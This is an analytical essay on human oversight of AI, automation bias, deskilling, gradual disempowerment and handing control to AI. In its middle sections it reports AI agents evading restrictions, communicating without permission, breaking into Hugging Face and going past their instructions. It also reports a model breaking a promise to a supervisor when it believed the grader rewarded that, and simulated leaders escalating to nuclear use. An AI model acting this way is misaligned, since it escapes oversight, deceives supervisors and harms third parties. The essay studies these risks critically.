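Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, depends partly on how much effort it takes to correct that output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

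Reviewers often have too little time for each case. An official who reviews 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinics, lists time pressure and the system's accuracy among the main causes of automation bias. At that pace, if the software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the official has to stay alert for a five-day week to find one mistake, on average.

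Many reviewers also have nothing to compare the machine's answer with. A loan officer who sees only the software's summary of a file can check whether the summary supports the recommendation, but not whether the summary left something out. People defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

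Overruling the software can also be riskier for the reviewer than following it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer gets 10 units of blame for wrongly overruling the software, but only 2 for approving one of its mistakes, because colleagues would have trusted it too. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will overrule the software only when at least 83% sure that it is wrong. One who is 60% sure will approve the decision, even though it is probably a mistake. An employer can create this problem unintentionally by asking for an explanation each time someone disagrees with the software.

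Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how careless people are at work, although a bored official with 200 files to review may behave more like the online workers than the experts.

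### People and AI together

A much larger body of research compares people working with AI to people working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of those without it.

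Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI system by itself. In these, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in older, mostly non-generative systems, where the result depended on whether the people or the AI system were more capable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI system, but fell short of the AI system alone by 0.54 when the AI system was better.

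This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to make delegation safe, because the argument's first premise is about cases where AI makes better decisions. In such cases, a reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose an AI system gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer who can't tell right decisions from wrong ones reverses 10 at random. On average, the reviewer corrects half a mistake and adds nine and a half new ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 86%.

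People can also trust AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of radiologists in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore reduce errors from trusting AI too much but increase errors from trusting it too little.

Oversight isn't only meant to improve average accuracy, though. A reviewer who makes routine decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster a year, and an experiment with a few short tasks is unlikely to include such a disaster. How people and AI share the work also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task than where they didn't divide it. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers. Both findings come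 from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine offers some of the best evidence, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with the correct one. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

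| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of them correctly. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so a hospital would have done better to follow them without asking these radiologists. The very experienced radiologists would have rated about 71% correctly, barely more than the suggestions alone. But no hospital should buy a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, and the radiologists had good reason to trust this one because its first ten suggestions were all correct.

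An AI system's help can also outweigh the harm from automation bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, measured people's accuracy before and after they saw an AI system's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the system would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. Students lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, so they would need a system that was right at least 42% of the time. Both thresholds are low, provided that the mistakes the system causes are no more dangerous than the ones it prevents.

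Training doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect their reasoning from its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice some of them received, and those physicians reasoned significantly worse.

A similar trial found that information about the AI's reliability did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate the model usually was, and a red, amber or green light that rated its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval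 1.4 to 13.9).

The lights gave the physicians independent information, which reviewers often lack. However, the lights came from three other language models, so the physicians still relied on AI to help them oversee AI. If all four models made the same mistake, the light would still be green.

Doctors in a real clinic may also be less suggestible than those in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. Software could tell the two sets of notes apart only slightly better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake, because the researchers hadn't planted any.

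### Robodebt and Ben Green's critique

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm through a calculation simple enough for a spreadsheet. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for welfare recipients who had understated their earnings. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight and flag the person for hiding A$13,000.

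Officials used to check such discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government went from handling about 20,000 cases a year to sending as many as 20,000 letters a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

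The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the method as early as 2014. The people in a position to stop the scheme could therefore have done so by acting on advice they already had, without needing to understand a complicated machine.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make such failures more likely. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. The rules then make flawed software look acceptable. An agency can tell its critics that an official makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong, without ever showing that the software is fit for its purpose.

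Green had tested part of this argument with Yiling Chen in 2019. They gave people the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions because they anchored on it, even though human reviewers are supposed to catch biased scores.

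Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit its case to democratic review. The physicians' trial with the coloured lights shows that the oversight requirement is practical, since an agency could also test its officials with planted errors.

Robodebt supports Green's view that checking individual cases can't repair a bad rule. But the scheme became much more harmful when the government removed officials' checks, so even weak human review may be better than none. Green's argument is strongest when an agency would not risk using the software without a human signature.

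### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A commander may have minutes to decide and no chance to correct a mistake, unlike an official who can reopen a welfare case years later. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested the most extreme case by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

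Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model picked any of the eight options that gave ground, even when it was losing.

The results are especially troubling for anyone who would judge an AI adviser by its record. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Its rivals had learned to expect restraint, and some lost because of it. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had said at higher levels of conflict. An officer who had supervised either model through months of minor incidents would have had good reason to trust it, but that trust would have been misplaced in a serious crisis.

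No person oversaw the models in Payne's simulations, so the results show what an officer might have to veto, but not whether the officer would veto it. Every game had a winner, which may have encouraged aggression. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and other features of that scenario may also have affected the results. The models were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Payne's tournament had no human players, but the paper cites an earlier exercise by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

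Soldiers may resist bad advice better than these results suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. In both groups, people abandoned their own answer for an AI system's wrong one less than 10% of the time. But the experiment measured only whether people followed incorrect advice, not whether they overlooked something the AI system had failed to mention. A commander in a nuclear crisis would also be under much more pressure and have less chance to check the answer.

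### How people supervise AI agents

A single AI agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the programming agent approved 97% of its requests to act. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, stopped 89% of the same commands.

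Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped only slightly here. The testers stopped only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because users get more done when the agent doesn't keep interrupting them. The testers also had no work of their own to lose. Some evidence from real use supports the result, though. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

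People were much more careful with larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because the user knows what the project is for and has fewer plans to approve. This fits the finding that people and AI do better when they divide the work. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, although it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

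Users also loosen their supervision as they gain experience. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

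That is how a sensible manager treats a reliable employee. It works only if the person notices the problem in time, which Wiener doubted in 1960. The people who stayed for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case experience changed people's habits less than it appears from the figures.

### Decisions that nobody gave to AI

In all these cases, people had given the software its role. The argument's third premise is that AI systems will often be able to take decisions that nobody assigned to them. An AI system would also need a reason to do so, though not necessarily ambition or malice. The usual explanation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. An agent that buys coffee for a retail company and one that schedules its deliveries could both do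 their jobs better with a larger budget, access to more systems and nobody able to switch them off.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave a mathematical version, in which power means having more outcomes within reach. For example, an agent might face two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a room from which it can reach any of three different outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's goal, it will choose the second door 75% of the time. Being switched off is like the first door, because it leaves only one outcome.

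The conclusion depends on how the agent gets its goal and how well it pursues that goal. The mathematics describes perfect planners whose goals could be almost anything, but developers don't pick goals at random and training doesn't produce perfect planners. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner, the lead researcher on the earlier paper, argued that a reward during training strengthens whatever patterns of behaviour led to it. A model rewarded for polite emails may simply become polite, without having reward as a goal or planning to get more of it. Seeking power also takes time and may fail, so an agent with a modest task may do better to work on the task directly.

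Experiments can partly answer whether models come to pursue rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In this kind of training, an automatic grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues high scores behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intend.

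To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and faced a task that they could finish only by breaking the promise.

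| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty earned a high score, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

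This weakens Turner's objection without refuting it. At least some models learn to act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is more than a fixed habit. But a model might pursue high scores for years without ever seeking power. The experiment also used unfinished models without safety training, mostly on programming tasks.

The result is a more direct problem for oversight, because a model that behaves well because it predicts a grader will check its work may behave differently once it predicts that nobody will check, or that the checker wants something else. Its test results would look as good as a trustworthy model's.

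In July 2026 AI agents went well beyond their instructions outside a planned experiment. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around these restrictions, communicated with each other without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

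Some of the agents' behaviour resembles what Bostrom predicted. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the whole group. A few noted that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, but the activity went ahead anyway. Yet the agents were also confused. Many already had the answer they needed and kept going because they misunderstood how the test would score it, so the break-in did not improve their results.

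The incident is a poor guide to how ordinary AI agents behave, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had asked them to break into software, though not Hugging Face's. But The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions.

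These incidents support only part of the third premise. They show that agents sometimes take powers nobody gave them, but not that agents can keep those powers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests the same day. To gain lasting authority over a company's decisions, an agent would have to avoid setting off such an alarm or become so useful that managers ignored it.

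The alarm could have come much earlier. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorized communication by an agent and some forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the immediate security problems and let the tests resume.

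## Whether decisions could be taken back

OpenAI was able to stop its tests on the day of the alarm partly because few people outside the company depended on them. A bank that had let AI agents run its lending for ten years would find it harder to stop. Its loan officers would have left, and its borrowers could go elsewhere while it trained new officers. The bank might still have the right to take back its lending decisions long after it had become unable to do so.

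### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They assume that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, although nothing guarantees this will continue.

Their second premise is about why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. A company needs workers, who spend their wages as customers. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even an ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins everybody who adopts it tends to die out.

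The third premise is that AI removes this need. If machines do the work and protect the government, and the companies that own them pay the taxes, a government loses little by neglecting everyone else. People's votes and purchases then carry less influence too, because people without wages have less to spend and voters can't pressure a government that ignores them by going on strike.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. A casino that profits from addicts has to employ people, some of whom may object or talk to a journalist, but it could use software to pick out the most vulnerable gamblers without that risk.

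The fifth premise is that the economy, the state and culture affect one another. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour them, and those laws bring in more money. Films and news written by AI might also persuade people that these changes are progress. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves. They call this an existential catastrophe.

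No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Tax software can collect money from whoever has it, and advertising software can sell to whoever can pay, each as its owner asked. In *Position*, a conference version of the argument, Kulveit and colleagues write that even gradual progress in AI poses a substantial risk "without any coordinated power-seeking". People lose influence because machines outcompete them, as in Critch's story of the production web.

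The second premise needs a qualification, because being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work or leave. Slave owners depended entirely on the work of people they treated terribly.

### States that live on oil

Oil-rich states offer a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their governments can pay their bills with little work or tax from most citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation, close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that a government that doesn't need to tax people has less reason to bargain with them, and can spend its oil money on benefits and security forces.

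In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Some oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969, and it still is.

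Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, and many work for the state, while the ruling family holds most of the power. People can therefore live comfortably in a state that doesn't need their work, but their comfort depends partly on rulers they can't easily replace.

AI could remove the need for people more thoroughly than oil does. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers, and they sell their oil to economies that run on human work. But the people who control the oil money keep their power, so oil states are better evidence that power could pass to a few people than that everyone could lose it.

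### Equipment, rivals and defenders

To take a decision back, people need equipment that works without the AI system. In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. More than two months later, workers were still operating some of the equipment manually. This was possible because the substations had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them, but a more modern grid might have had neither.

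To reverse a decision to replace staff with AI, a company also needs people to hire. Klarna could rebuild its customer service after relying too much on AI because other companies still employed and trained people for that work. If every company had automated at the same time, Klarna would have had to train new staff from scratch.

Competition can discourage companies and armies from putting people back in charge, even when they could. Like the boards in Critch's example, they might be willing to do it if all their rivals did, but unwilling to go first.

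Companies can sometimes agree to change together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses railway gauges as an example of lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse because so much else depends on it. Yet in 1886 the railways of the American South changed the gauge of about 11,500 miles of track in two days. They had agreed on the date in advance, and all gained from joining the national network. Companies would find it much harder to agree to give up profitable software.

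The new arrangement would also have defenders. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI entrepreneurs and the many people whose jobs depend on AI companies. They would have money and votes, and they could sincerely believe that returning decisions to humans would make everyone poorer. Their opponents might struggle to answer them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote and hold formal authority but no longer have the expertise to challenge AI systems' decisions.

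### Evidence on lost skills

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how 19 experienced doctors there performed without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

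But researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the patients differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure also didn't fall significantly, though one would expect it to if the doctors had become less skilled. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal".

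There is more evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld the answers caused no such loss. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help didn't finish significantly faster. They understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively.

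How people use AI seems to affect their skills more than whether they have it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant. They asked for help more often when they had less to lose by asking. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, though this may be because weaker players asked for more help. Later performance depended more on how much people had still reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI assistant less when they got feedback on how their recent use affected their own practice.

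For the first few years after a bank handed loan decisions to software, it could ask its retired loan officers to come back, even if they were out of practice. After thirty years, it would depend on people who had always worked with the software and had never learned to make the decisions themselves. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters already feared that they couldn't do parts of their job without AI.

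The evidence is still thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that research on earlier technologies mostly doesn't show a general loss of ability. Most of the newer experiments lasted hours or weeks, and none of those described above tested whether managers lose their judgement after delegating for years.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues tried to work out when lost skills would become a trap. Their model tracks human capability (H), from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI (D) over time. The AI's capability (K) is measured on the same scale as H.

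dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives the rate at which human capability, H, changes. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, the share 1 − D, and they learn slowly if they know almost nothing. The small number ε keeps learning possible even when capability is zero. People forget at a rate that grows with D. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (K is above H) and when others already delegate. The constants α, β, γ and δ set the strength of learning, forgetting, the response to better AI, and social pressure.

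Each process speeds up the other. People who delegate get worse at the work, which gives them more reason to delegate. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation and recorded their average capability at the end:

| AI capability (K) | Human capability (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Capability falls most steeply when K is around 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. The threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they change the constants. It is lower for AI that covers a wider range of tasks, which is how they explain why calculators did little harm.

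The threshold comes from the simulation. In the equations alone, people can either keep their full capability or lose all of it for any K below 1, depending on where they start. If K is 0.9 and the constants have their standard values, people who start with 99% of full capability and delegate 1% of their tasks gradually stop delegating, while people who start with 80% and delegate 10% end up delegating everything. The simulated people started with about 80% of full capability and delegated about 10% of their tasks, so the threshold partly reflects that choice of starting point.

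The model's calibration is weak. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting separately for students, colonoscopy doctors, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. Each estimate rests on a single observed decline, and a model with one adjustable number can always match one observation. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on certain simulator tasks as a 38% fall in average capability. They also write that pilots kept their motor skills, but according to the title of one of the two studies they cite for this, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills".

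They also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. With only three adjustable numbers, the model explained 94.6% of the variation. But internet access is a poor measure of how much thinking pupils delegate, and scores could have fallen for many other reasons. Park and colleagues accept that these data can't establish a cause and call the threshold a hypothesis.

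The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But its figures for recovery disagree: the main text gives about 78 units of time and the supplement about 2,000. Under the first equation, with the paper's standard values, people who stop using AI completely take about 92 units to go from no capability to half, which is less than eight years if a unit is a month. With the same values, people who delegate everything take about 150 units to lose 99% of their capability, so relearning is not dramatically slower than forgetting.

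In the model, people's capability stays low because they keep delegating to AI. As long as AI is better at the work, they have no reason to practise. When K is 0.9, requiring them to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, which is nearly double but still low. The model therefore supports the worry about rivals and incentives more than the idea that lost skills can never be recovered.

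### Objections and replies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into supervising AI, much as workers who once lifted loads by hand came to operate cranes.

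Most executives in the survey saw no effect on productivity or jobs, which fits the prediction of slow adoption. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude does not fit it, although an AI company is hardly typical. Slow adoption would delay the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would not refute their argument, which does not depend on how soon that happens.

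The prediction about supervision is easier to doubt. The people who tested Claude Code missed most of the dangerous commands, so being a supervisor doesn't guarantee real authority. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that control also includes audits, limits on what a system can access, and automatic stops like the one that ended the fall in the E-mini. These can work without constant attention, but someone still has to understand the system well enough to design them. In an extension of their model, Park and colleagues found that people can make up for losing one skill by practising another, but only until AI becomes good at both.

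AI Impacts' observation that people don't usually lose power by owning superior software counts against Kulveit and colleagues' argument too. Their best reply is that all the examples come from a world that still needs people's work. No haulage firm has used a route planner in a country whose government and economy could do without its citizens. This makes the observation weaker evidence about the future, but it also means Kulveit and colleagues have no direct example of their own.

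One of the most detailed critiques, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is based on legal rights. Davidson describes it as very rough notes. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax the AI systems. People with money would also still decide which films and news get an audience. Davidson expects this to lead to extreme inequality, with power passing to a small group of people.

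A few dozen people might control the leading governments and AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how they too would lose power, unless the AI systems were misaligned. As in the earlier reply to Critch, honest AI advisers could warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

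One reply is that a legal right can outlast the power that once came with it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and a state run largely by software might have little reason to protect shareholders who contribute nothing. However, the shift in power away from English kings involved open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. The monarchy's history shows that formal and real authority can separate permanently, but it is poor evidence that powerful people would let this happen without a fight.

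Much of the disagreement depends on whom the AI systems serve. If a finance ministry's AI system served the minister personally, the minister would keep real authority and might gain a dangerous amount of it. If it served the ministry's official mission, it could treat the minister's wishes as an obstacle, and the minister might only sign what it produced. Both systems could count as aligned. Davidson's argument works best for systems that serve the official personally, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument works best for systems that serve the institution's mission.

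Davidson also sketches the most convincing version of the opposing case. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete, and people gain an advantage by using systems that serve them slightly badly. They come to think it fair for AI to pursue some aims of its own, and they prefer AI advisers that play down the long-term risks. A shrinking minority still wants the truth. Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because people would also have millions of AI systems working on how to correct it.

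Davidson also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People would understand it better as it developed, and they could use AI to help solve it. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the resistance that could slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks the highly skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than those workers were. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so people might not lose influence everywhere at once.

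These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. But the machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, and protests often succeed because someone needs the protesters' work. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use because the studios needed new scripts. Studios that could do without writers would have had much less reason to agree. If people wait until the harm is obvious, they may still have time to respond but no longer be able to put pressure on anyone.

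*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as a question of whether people can keep or regain meaningful influence as they become more dependent on AI. Klarna and the Ukrainian electricity companies met that standard, but neither had spent a generation depending on AI, and both could still find people who knew how to do the work.

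## Whether people should keep control if AI decides better

The argument's fifth premise is that a future people do not control will be bad by human values. This is in tension with the first premise, that AI systems will be much better than people at making decisions. If a bank's software makes sounder loans than its loan officers did, the bank's customers may lose nothing when the bank can no longer take lending back from the software. Competence alone doesn't guarantee a good future, since a very competent system can pursue a bad aim. But some people think that if an AI system is both competent and benevolent, humanity should choose handover, the deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction to AI systems.

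Supporters of handing control to AI want people to survive and live well, but a few people in the AI industry would accept humanity's disappearance if something better replaced it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports hearing this view in San Francisco but doesn't think it is common.

### The case for handover

Most people judge a government largely by what it provides. They want safe streets, prompt medical treatment and a pension they can live on, and few would insist that a human official calculate the pension. On this view the state is a service, and automating it is acceptable if the result is better. A finance ministry is harder to automate than a pension office, but the same reasoning applies to both.

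The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of this reasoning in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He describes several forms of handover, and Teslo thinks he favours one called "God". In it, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Supporters of handing control to AI often compare it to adopting self-driving cars, according to Mills (2026) in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If self-driving cars killed half as many, continuing to rely on human drivers would mean about 600,000 more deaths a year. Supporters would apply the same argument to an AI system that could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better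 than any person, and some consider it unethical to refuse such a system control.

The comparison to driving is strong because bad drivers endanger other people. Someone who chooses a career badly mostly harms themselves, but a parliament that handles an epidemic badly harms children and foreigners, who never had a vote. Its members therefore can't defend their mistakes as a matter of purely personal freedom.

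Most people already have little control over society. In a country with 50 million voters, one vote almost never decides an election. And if AI would otherwise concentrate power in a few dozen people, as Davidson fears, the realistic alternative to a benevolent AI ruler may be rule by those people.

Finally, free people often limit their own power. Many governments have given control of interest rates to a central bank, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. Handing control to AI would be a far larger step, but people could take it for a similar reason.

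### The case against handover

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed the old saying that a good despot would provide the best government. He pointed out that such a despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good. The result would be one ruler of "superhuman mental activity" and a "mentally passive people". Mill thought that people who have no say in public affairs stop learning and caring about them.

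Joshua Krook makes a similar argument about AI in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025). Krook expects that relying on human judgement will at some point stop making sense. After that, people could gradually lose abilities they now take for granted, including critical thinking and caring for each other.

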